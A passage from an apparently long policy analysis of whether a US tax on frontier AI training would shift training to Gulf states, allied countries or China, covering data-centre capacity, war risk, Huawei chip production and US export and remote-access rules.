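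Chip supply could also have held the campus back. Epoch writes that the reported export agreements let G42, Oracle or both buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Each current-generation chip is equivalent to roughly 2.5 H100s, so a year's allowance would just about fill the first two buildings. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved a first batch of up to 35,000 chips for G42. The July 2026 exemption for approved companies may since have made the allowance irrelevant.

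### Saudi Arabia's plans

Saudi Arabia is further behind. Its data centres, including those that do no AI work, had 467 megawatts of capacity in early 2026, up from 68 in 2021, according to official figures in Fortune's *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (2026). That is about half the capacity Colossus 2 alone had in September. Humain, the government-backed AI company, aims for 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034.

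Its first sites are modest. Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025) reported plans for up to 100 megawatts each in Riyadh and Dammam, with openings due in the second quarter of 2026. Humain is also building 100 megawatts of a 360-megawatt project with the developer DataVolt, according to NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt*. (NEOM is the new city that the kingdom is building on the Red Sea.)

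The most important project for frontier training is a 500-megawatt data centre that Elon Musk announced with Humain in November 2025 for his AI company. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) notes that Humain said the same week that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and that the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000, about 6% of that number. In October 2026, Humain and Nvidia announced a smaller project of about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, starting before the end of the year, with larger deployments from mid-2027. Companies still need US licences to export chips to Saudi Arabia, so approvals are a better guide than planned purchases to what will open soon.

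### Gulf money and electricity

Gulf governments can raise large sums quickly and order state-owned utilities to serve AI sites first. An American developer may have to deal with several utilities, a regional grid operator, regulators and local landowners. The state energy company Masdar raised $5 billion from 13 banks for a $6.1 billion project that combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 GWh of batteries (Nagraj, 2026, *Masdar secures funding for $6.1bn 'round-the-clock' clean energy project*). When full, the batteries could supply 1 GW for 19 hours, enough to run a large data centre through the night.

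Still, the full 5 GW campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The six Gulf monarchies together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that the United States, its main allies and India generate nearly three times as much as the United States alone. The allies and India together therefore generate about ten times as much as the Gulf, though most of that electricity is already in use.

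Wealth gives the Gulf states only a limited advantage as hosts, because the big American cloud companies can pay for data centres from their own profits and Gulf funds also invest elsewhere. The UAE's fund MGX is backing a French data-centre project worth more than $30 billion, and the UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's American sites as part of its deal for US chips. Saudi Arabia has been restraining public spending, and Humain has started a fund to bring in outside investors. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told Fortune that the fund is "industrial policy in a venture wrapper", meant to attract demand for Saudi computing. Since Saudi Arabia needs to attract customers in this way, it would probably offer good terms to a developer avoiding a tax.

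### The war with Iran

In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and mapped its supposed location. Reuters' sources say the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack in the war.

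The threat has changed the plans for the campus. Four of the six people who spoke to Reuters said the UAE will probably replace the campus with a network of data centres across the country. Officials are considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings, and may put the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. The first gigawatt should go ahead at the original site with some extra protection. G42 says the work is progressing as planned.

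Spreading the data centres out makes them harder to destroy but less useful for training, because the chips in one run constantly exchange results. If the remaining 4 GW were split into four 1 GW sites, each could still host a large run. Twenty 200 MW sites would be better suited to inference.

The Carnegie model includes two illustrative versions of the war:

| Scenario | Construction delay | Rise in building costs other than computing equipment | War insurance, share of capital spending per year | Value of an Emirati site compared with an American one |
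|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | none | none | none | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% lower |
| Long war | 1 year | 20% | 1% | 7.8% lower |

In the long war, the UAE falls from first place to sixth. Each 1% of revenue is worth about 1.7% of a site's value, so a US levy of about 1% of revenue would make up for the short war, and one of about 4.6% would make up for the long war. Finland, Canada and India each need a levy of less than 3.2%. A rising tax would therefore make the UAE one of the first attractive places if companies expect a short war, but it would make the other three attractive before the UAE if they expect a long one.

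Evidence from late 2026 partly supports both versions. Khazna finished the first two buildings in the year planned, which suggests the war has not delayed them by close to twelve months. But the later phases are the ones being redesigned, and any delay to them has yet to appear. Workers and materials may also be harder to get, because the fighting disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah and some developers relaxed their rules on working in person.

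Insurance is the least certain cost. Epoch estimates that Stargate UAE will cost $37.9 billion when complete. At the model's rates, insuring it would cost $190 million to $380 million a year. After the war began, insurers quoted 5%, a nineteen-fold rise, which would bring full cover to $1.9 billion a year. They have also lowered the amounts they will cover. The head of Constellation Energy, an American power company, asked who would insure a $20 billion site that a $5,000 drone could destroy. Even an insured developer that lost a cluster during a training run could wait a long time to replace it, because memory is sold out years ahead.

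### The Gulf or the allies?

The main argument for the Gulf is speed. Its governments can approve a site, find the power and overrule local opponents faster than almost any democracy, and delay is the largest cost in the Carnegie model. Distance from customers matters little for training, because users don't connect to the machines during a run. The Gulf also has a large building ready for an American developer, while most of the allies have only announced projects. Several US states have considered limits on new data centres, which gives companies a reason to look abroad even without a tax.

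Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept much of this but warn against relying on the Gulf. Besides the war, they cite Gulf governments' close ties to China, their interest in using AI for surveillance, and doubts about whether their grids are reliable enough. Like the research organisation GovAI, they also think the UAE lacks a substantial cost advantage. Their report advocates building in democracies, but the engineering and insurance problems it describes are real regardless.

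American influence makes the Gulf less attractive to a company avoiding an American tax. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China to get advanced chips, and it needs a steady supply of new ones, so it would have good reason to cooperate if Washington objected to companies training there to avoid the tax. Saudi Arabia is more exposed to American pressure because each shipment needs a licence. Canada and France have more room to refuse, though they too depend on American chips.

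The dependence on Nvidia adds to the uncertainty. Jensen Huang, who had personal relationships with Gulf leaders, left as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026. Sam Winter-Levy, one of the Carnegie report's three authors, told Hancock that he expects Nvidia to honour its existing contracts there but to check more carefully who uses the chips. Essaid (2026) is more optimistic in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, which suggests that uncertainty over American policy could give the region's technology companies an edge.

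Allied countries also have political obstacles. Residents can fight a data centre or a power line for years, and copyright law in some of these countries may make frontier training difficult. A developer may have little use for a French site, even one with a grid connection, if its lawyers advise against training there.

In the first year or two of a tax, the UAE would probably receive more frontier training than any single ally, because its new site is already intended for OpenAI. A company choosing a new location in 2027 would have good reason to prefer Canada, Finland or France unless the Gulf became safer. Large companies could also train in both the Gulf and allied countries to avoid depending on either.

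### How much training they could absorb

Nobody has published an estimate of how much frontier training these countries could take. A rough estimate needs three figures: how much new capacity will open, how much of it developers could use for frontier training, and how much frontier training there is to move.

Europe 2031 projects about 2 GW in Europe at the end of 2026 and 21 GW by 2031. Steady growth between the two would be about 60% a year, giving 3.2 GW at the end of 2027 and 8.2 GW at the end of 2029. The three-year figure for Saudi Arabia assumes that Humain reaches about half of its 2030 target by the end of 2029. Canada, India and South Korea have announced 12.6 GW at their largest sites, and a quarter of that seems reasonable to expect by the end of 2029. Their one-year figure, which also includes Japan, is little more than a guess.

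| Region | New AI capacity by end of 2027 | By end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 0.3 GW | 1.1 GW |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.2 GW | 1.0 GW |
| Europe | 1.2 GW | 6.2 GW |
| Canada, India, Japan and South Korea | 0.5 GW | 3.2 GW |
| Total | 2.2 GW | 11.5 GW |

Developers couldn't use all of this. Many sites will be too small, and other customers have already reserved space in the larger ones. Suppose frontier training could take a quarter of the capacity opening in the first year, and a third over three years, when developers would have time to sign leases before construction:

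2.2 GW × 1/4 ≈ 0.55 GW by the end of 2027

11.5 GW × 1/3 ≈ 3.8 GW by the end of 2029

If five American developers each trained on a site close in size to the largest of the time, about 1.5 GW in 2027 and 2.5 GW in 2029, together they would use 7.5 GW and 12.5 GW respectively. The permitted hosts could absorb about 7% of that demand within one year and 30% within three.

These estimates change considerably under other reasonable assumptions. If OpenAI's two buildings in Abu Dhabi were the only suitable site, the one-year figure would be 3%. If Stargate UAE reached its full gigawatt by January 2028, as Epoch forecasts, and OpenAI used all of it for training, the figure would be about 20%. The three-year figure is 15% if developers can use a sixth of the new capacity and 46% if they can use half.

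Swapping inference and training between existing sites would add to these totals, mostly in the first year, but few sites in these countries are large enough. The 8 million new H100-equivalents redirected in the earlier illustration would need roughly 4 to 6 GW at the densities Epoch expects for Stargate UAE. That is two or three times the capacity all these countries combined are likely to open in 2027, so the supply of powered buildings would limit leakage more than the supply of chips that year.

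If war kept all frontier training out of the Gulf, the three-year figure would fall only from 30% to about 25%, because Europe and the other allies account for four-fifths of the new capacity. However, they would have to open several gigawatt-scale sites on time, and none has opened one yet.

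## Could frontier training move to China?

China is a poor destination for a Western developer that wants to avoid a tax. US law keeps the best chips out, and Chinese data centres are small by American standards and already have Chinese customers. But Chinese developers, which a US tax wouldn't cover, could grow while taxed American ones shrink. Training is more likely to shift to China this way, though the supply of chips is the main limit. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

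### Western developers in China

An American company needs a licence to put advanced chips in a data centre in Shanghai, and for Nvidia's newer chips, officials start from a presumption that they will refuse. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications case by case only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, which is an H100 with more memory, has a TPP of about 15,800 and qualifies. The B300 does 13,500 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, so its TPP is:

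13,500 × 4 = 54,000

That is more than twice the limit. Even with a licence, the developer would train on much older chips than it has at home.

An AI developer could rent machines already in China, but they are in small clusters. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the country's largest, with the computing power of about 81,000 H100 chips. A training run that took three months on all of Colossus 2 would take about four and a half years there.

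Renting Huawei's chips could also be illegal. Huawei got TSMC to make many of the processors in its older chips by hiding that it was the customer, and BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's AI chips could violate the ban on using illegally exported items. The developer would also have to keep its most valuable secret, the finished model, on a Chinese company's machines.

### Untaxed Chinese rivals

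Chinese developers could benefit from an American tax without moving any training, because they already train where it doesn't apply and their models can compete. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China level with a G7-led group of countries in AI models, although the G7 side dominates semiconductors and cloud computing. If American developers raised their prices to cover the tax, some customers would switch to Chinese models.

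Serving new customers takes chips that could otherwise be used for training. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei can't make enough chips even for buyers in China. So a Chinese developer that suddenly won many American customers might have to train less for a while.

The chip market is a more direct route. If Chinese companies were free to buy, they would be among the first to buy the chips that taxed developers no longer ordered. Export controls prevent this, which is probably the main way the controls limit leakage from a US tax.

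The import data suggest that China has about 10% of the world's AI computing power, which would be roughly 4 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI alone has about 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. How quickly Chinese developers could expand depends on how many chips China can make and import.

### How controls limit Chinese chipmaking

Chip factories print circuits onto silicon with lithography machines. The Dutch company ASML makes all of the most precise ones, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and has never sold one to China. The United States tightened its export rules on chipmaking tools in October 2022. In 2023 Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of equipment, and the Netherlands began requiring them for the better versions of ASML's older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light.

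SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, has to use those older machines. It prints fine patterns in several passes, which is slower, costs more and makes defects in each layer more likely. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the 224 million of the TSMC process that Nvidia is using for its Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should be about 20% denser, but TSMC is improving its processes too, and Epoch AI expects the twofold gap to last through 2030.

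A less mature process also makes large chips disproportionately expensive. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of working dies drops exponentially as the dies get bigger. In Epoch AI's example, 70% of phone processors measuring 137 square millimetres work. For an AI processor of 800 square millimetres with the same density of defects, the share is:

0.70^(800/137) ≈ 12%

Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the Ascend 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies so that fewer would be wasted in manufacturing.

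The allies' export rules have gaps. The United States restricts sales to China of Lam Research's machines for etching deep channels through silicon, but Japan's Tokyo Electron can still sell similar ones there. Most machines for bonding one die on top of another are not controlled. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company that makes them, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

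Memory is a tighter limit than processors for now. In December 2024 the United States announced controls on exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. Chinese companies had already stockpiled about 13 million stacks, enough for one or two million of Huawei's Ascend chips, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on Chinese memory makers and smugglers.

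The main Chinese supplier, CXMT, makes ordinary DRAM in large volumes but has only just started making HBM. It used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm whose estimates Epoch AI uses, expects that to reach 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. CXMT is also about two generations behind the leading makers.

In 2024, Huawei also got around SMIC's limits by buying roughly $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC through a shell company called Sophgo. Since January 2025, foundries have had to make checks meant to prevent such purchases.

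### Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 production by working out how many chips each of its sources of memory could support.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory than HBM, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

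Huawei's 1.5 million chips have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will probably sell 5.9 million chips with the power of 23 million H100s, so Huawei's total is 3.8% of Nvidia's. The upper end of Epoch AI's range is 6%.

For 2028, Epoch AI counted only Chinese-made HBM. It started from the wafer estimates for CXMT, assumed Huawei gets 65% of the output, added a smaller supplier called XMC, and allowed five months from wafer to finished chip. On these assumptions, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents that year, roughly 1% of Nvidia's nearly 100 million.

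That doesn't mean Huawei's share is falling from 4% to 1%, because the 2026 figure includes foreign and slower memory and the 2028 figure doesn't. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would already be at about 0.5% in 2026, so by that measure its share doubles. Epoch AI splits the gap into how much more usable HBM Nvidia has and how much more computing it gets from each gigabyte:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200 times

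2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100 times

China's memory shortage eases, but Nvidia's chips improve so much that the gap only halves.

The 1% is therefore a low estimate of what Huawei will make. If Huawei built another 750,000 chips like the 950PR in 2028, they would add nearly 400,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.4% of Nvidia's output. Smuggled HBM would add more, but even ten times the domestic supply, which Epoch AI considers implausible, would raise the share only to about 11%.

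*China's AI Chip Deficit*, which McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives similar figures. Huawei would make 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, on assumptions he considered generous to Huawei. McGuire argues for keeping the controls, but Epoch AI's separate estimate for 2026 is almost the same as his.

### The Horinger data centre

A frontier run depends partly on how many chips are in one place, which production figures don't measure. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of Huawei's campus from satellite pictures. They counted and measured the cooling units on each building to work out how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. Four buildings had dense enough cooling for AI chips, with 286 megawatts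 between them. Blurred fan blades and water vapour above the cooling towers suggested that three of the four buildings were running.

Cottier and Bye then assumed that each running building was filled with the chips Huawei was selling about four months before it opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, which together make up the 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. They put this at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Colossus 2 has since grown, and the same total is about 5.5% of its late-November figure of 1,475,000 H100-equivalents.

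Horinger would have matched the world's largest AI data centre of August 2024, going by Epoch AI's list of record holders. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, so it is likely to fall further behind the largest data centres.

China has enough electricity for frontier training. Horinger uses 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, which is two and a half times the per-chip figure for Colossus 2. China can supply this extra power more easily than most countries. Goujon and colleagues rate it ahead in energy, and Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe a vast expansion of its power supply. Unlike allied countries, which can get chips but lack powered buildings, China has the powered buildings but can't get enough chips.

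The Chinese developer Z.ai says it has finished a much larger site, a 1-gigawatt data center that uses only Chinese chips, and has switched part of it on (James 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*). At Horinger's power use per H100-equivalent, a full gigawatt would support about 480,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than half of Huawei's 2026 output, so the site will probably be partly empty for some time.

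### More favourable forecasts

Some forecasters expect China to catch up sooner. The consultancy Futurum predicts in *Escape Velocity* that China will make competitive AI processors in 2027 or 2028 and the current generation of HBM by 2028. It points to Huawei's AI chip revenue, which it says rose from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) gives $7.5 billion for all of 2025. If both figures are right and count the same things, Huawei earned nearly two-thirds of its 2025 AI chip revenue in the last quarter. Revenue is also a weak guide to computing power, because scarce chips sell at high prices.

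A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China has a very serious chance of overtaking the United States in computing after 2030, because by then China may have its own EUV machines and American developers may be short of electricity. This forecast is compatible with Huawei staying far behind until 2030. Epoch AI also thinks Chinese EUV machines are unlikely before then.

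Huawei's plan for the 2030s is to stack layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding, because SMIC can't make transistors much smaller. It is trying this on phone chips first and reports that the first one fits 54% more transistors into the same area. AI chips are much bigger and hotter, and the first Ascend to use the technique should arrive in 2030. Nvidia plans to stack denser circuits in 2028. Somala and Bye (2026) note in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei presented a faster roadmap in September, but they still don't expect it to catch up with Nvidia.

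In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 if China's memory makers increased their HBM production 18-fold from the end of 2026. That would be only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia should make in 2028, but it would be 14 to 20 times Huawei's current output and enough for several very large training runs at once.

### Lawful imports of Nvidia chips

The quickest way for China to get more computing power would be to buy it. The January 2026 rule on the H200 and similar chips allows this under several conditions. The exporter has to certify that:

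- American customers won't wait longer for their orders as a result.
- Making the chips won't take foundry capacity away from similar or better chips for American users.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau won't exceed half of what American customers have received.
- The buyer screens anyone who uses the chips remotely.

An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment. The easier treatment applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through America, where the government collects a 25% tariff.

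The promise about American customers is hard to keep while TSMC can't fill its orders. A tax on American training might make it easier to keep, since fewer American companies would be waiting for chips, but officials could still refuse the licence.

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company could buy up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland. At that limit, the ten together could have bought about a million.

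Far fewer chips reached the mainland. Several large internet companies got about 10,000 each. In November about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government wouldn't approve large imports, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. At $30,000 each, a guess based on the H100's launch price, that is about 80,000 chips. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion at that price. Either the estimate of that stockpile is too high, or Nvidia recorded most of those sales in other quarters or has not recorded them yet.

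On November 17, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these AI chips to China. Nvidia also left the shipments out of its forecast for the next quarter (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Kress didn't explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

The chips in Hong Kong are still the largest reserve China could draw on quickly. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so 600,000 of them equal two-thirds of Huawei's production this year in computing power. Chinese buyers clearly want them. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that in late October a seller in mainland China quoted roughly three times the previous year's price for a server with eight H200s. Whether the Hong Kong chips enter the mainland now depends mainly on the Chinese government.

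### Do controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

As Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang argued for years that the United States should keep selling chips to China. In April he called giving up the market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Critics of the controls also argue that Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, which uses the revenue to build better chips. If so, controls that limit leakage today could increase it later.

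There is good evidence that Chinese chipmakers are attracting money. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise 60% in 2026, to $12 billion. CXMT's shares rose nearly 500% on their first day of trading in the summer, and ByteDance signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the company, according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026).

Supporters of the controls reply that China would try to develop its own chips anyway. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the main AI chip controls, and when Washington allowed H200 sales in 2026, the Chinese government held the chips back to avoid depending on American technology. China has reason to worry about its supply, since Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a semiconductor supply shock.

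The stockpile in Hong Kong shows that relaxing controls now wouldn't end the drive for self-sufficiency. The controls may still have strengthened that drive, since a country that has lost access once has more reason to fear losing it again. They probably sped up Chinese investment, but investment yields less progress when the best tools aren't for sale. For a US tax that began in 2027, the lost imports would matter more than any extra Chinese production for at least the first three years. The objection that controls spur Chinese production is stronger for a tax meant to last into the 2030s.

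### Does efficient training make scarce chips matter less?

If Chinese developers can train good models with little computing power, a shortage of chips may not hold them back much. The best evidence for this comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, which says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token. Meituan trained it on about 35 trillion tokens. A standard approximation, six operations per active parameter per token, gives the total:

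6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations

Using all the parameters every time would have taken 33 times as many. Cunningham calculates that the final run would have lasted about a month and finds Meituan's account plausible.

Independent tests put LongCat level with Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the best models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, is much stronger, and Cunningham estimates that its main training run took only about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could do that in about 49 days (range 33 to 146). Huawei should make about 320,000 of these chips in 2026, so a few developers could each have such a cluster. They would need it for many months, because the main run may be a fifth or less of the computing used to develop a model.

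But Moonshot and DeepSeek still appear to use Nvidia chips for their most important training. Epoch AI reports that Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they couldn't complete a run. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also says that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only notable developer it examined that had disclosed training on Ascend chips in its technical documents.

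Software is one obstacle to frontier training on Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for these chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. Chinese chips also lag further behind Nvidia's in training than in inference. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of three to five Ascend chips in inference and eight to ten in frontier training.

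The main reply to the efficiency argument is that American developers can use the same methods on far more chips. In Cunningham's model, 50,000 GB300s could repeat the Kimi K3 run in five days. Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 590,000 GB300s, so in theory it could repeat the run in about ten hours. Efficiency lets Chinese developers build better models than they otherwise could, but it doesn't remove the American lead.

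How much the chip shortage reduces the risk from training in China depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the risk comes mainly from the most capable models, the shortage keeps most of it out of China. If the risk begins at a fixed level of ability, better methods will let smaller clusters reach that level every year, and a leakage rate measured by computing would be too low. Suppose a Chinese developer needs a quarter as much computing as an American one to reach the same ability. Ten units of new training in China could then replace 40 lost in America, so a leakage rate of 10% measured by computing would be 40% measured by ability.

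Efficient training also makes it harder to tax runs inside the United States. A 2023 US executive order set 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for reporting a training run. A tax with the same threshold would not apply to a run like Kimi K3's, even if it took place in Texas.

### How much training Chinese rivals could add

For the first year of a tax, two sources of extra training in China seem realistic. The government could release the H200s in Hong Kong, or developers could switch chips from inference to training. Suppose a third of the H200s went to frontier training, and developers switched 5% of the chips China already has:

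600,000 × 1/3 = 200,000 H100-equivalents

4 million × 5% = 200,000 H100-equivalents

Five American developers, each training on a 1.5-gigawatt site in 2027, would together use about 8.9 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's ratio of computing to power. The extra Chinese training would be about 4.5% of that total.

The leakage rate depends on how much training the tax prevents in America. If it prevented 10% of the 8.9 million, the Chinese expansion would offset 45% of the reduction. If it prevented 30%, the same expansion would offset only 15%, because China would have no more chips to add.

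Both rates are closer to upper limits than to forecasts, because they apply only if the tax causes the expansion. The Chinese government has kept the H200s out for reasons unrelated to American taxes, and it might or might not let them in whatever Congress does. Customers who left American developers would also need inference, which would leave fewer chips to switch to training.

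## Does renting chips in other countries get around the controls?

Chinese developers that can't import the best Nvidia chips can rent them in other countries, and until November 2026 US law let them rent as many as they liked. Data centres abroad now need a licence to supply Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. American and European developers can still rent abroad without limit, so the new rule doesn't stop them from moving training to avoid a tax.

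### Why renting was legal

Export controls apply when a chip goes to a new country or a new user. A company that rents chips never receives them. It sends its code and data to a data centre over a network, then downloads the trained model. In 2014 BIS reaffirmed its 2009 opinion that providing computing power over a network falls outside its rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

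From November 2023, a Chinese company therefore needed a licence to install its own advanced chips in Malaysia, but not to rent the same kind from a Malaysian company. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), said chips could sit in the Malaysian state of Johor "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in".

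BIS began to close this gap before November. Since January 2026, companies applying to sell H200s to China have had to give BIS a list of remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, the agency was mapping how Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips overseas.

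### What the November rule requires

The November rule regulates chip rental indirectly, through the chips that data centres receive. Sellers need a licence for chips going to a foreign data centre if they know it will supply "significant" computing to companies headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million points of TPP.

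The limit applies to the computing supplied to these customers, regardless of the data centre's size. Suppose a data centre in Johor has 10,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to a company in Shenzhen. At 15,800 TPP each, that is 7.9 million TPP, which is allowed. The rule adds together sites that share work as one system, which it calls "linked data centers". If the owner rents the same customer another 400 H100s at a linked site, the total is 14.2 million TPP and the owner needs a licence.

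The rule depends on what sellers know at the time of the sale, under the same broad definition of knowledge as in the rest of US export law. BIS expects chip exporters, foundries and data centres to check whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. If a data centre takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips, it needs a licence at that point, even if it bought the chips before the rule existed. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the rule, because the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American parts doesn't apply.

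Data centres that were already above the limit have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case, so some Chinese customers may keep their capacity. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

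### How small the threshold is

Dividing the limit by each chip's TPP gives the number of chips a data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a licence:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 ≈ 220 B300s

The 760 H100s would use less than 1 megawatt, not counting cooling. The economist Garcia Herrero writes in her newsletter that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre (*ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, 2026).

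Frontier training is far beyond it. A run that took three months on Colossus 2 would take 485 years on 760 H100s. Kimi K3's much smaller main run, as Cunningham estimates it, is a fairer comparison. If each H100 worked at 40% of its top speed of 990 trillion operations a second, the run would take:

2.4 × 10²⁵ ÷ (760 × 990 × 10¹² × 40%) ≈ 80 million seconds, or two and a half years

To finish in three months, Moonshot would need about 7,700 H100s, ten times the limit. It could still use 760 H100s for small experiments or to adapt a model it had already trained.

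A developer might try to get around the limit by renting just under 760 H100s from each of ten companies. Tang and Tran (2026) foresaw this in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Members of their working group said that if a developer could split its work across ten clusters, the threshold would have to be a tenth of the size of the run officials wanted to stop. The November threshold is about that low for a run like Kimi K3's. Adding up linked sites helps when one company runs them all, but ten unrelated companies may have no way of knowing about one another. The developer would lose time, though, because distant sites exchange results slowly.

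### How much Chinese developers were renting

Nobody appears to have published a total. BIS didn't quantify the computing involved when it announced the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Garcia Herrero says Chinese companies dominate the rental market in South-East Asia, which suggests a large amount, but the other evidence consists of individual cases:

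- White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in the summer that Moonshot had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.
- The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, as The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) notes.
- Moonshot also looked for capacity at European cloud companies, Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, reported. It mainly wanted chips for inference but asked about training clusters too, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

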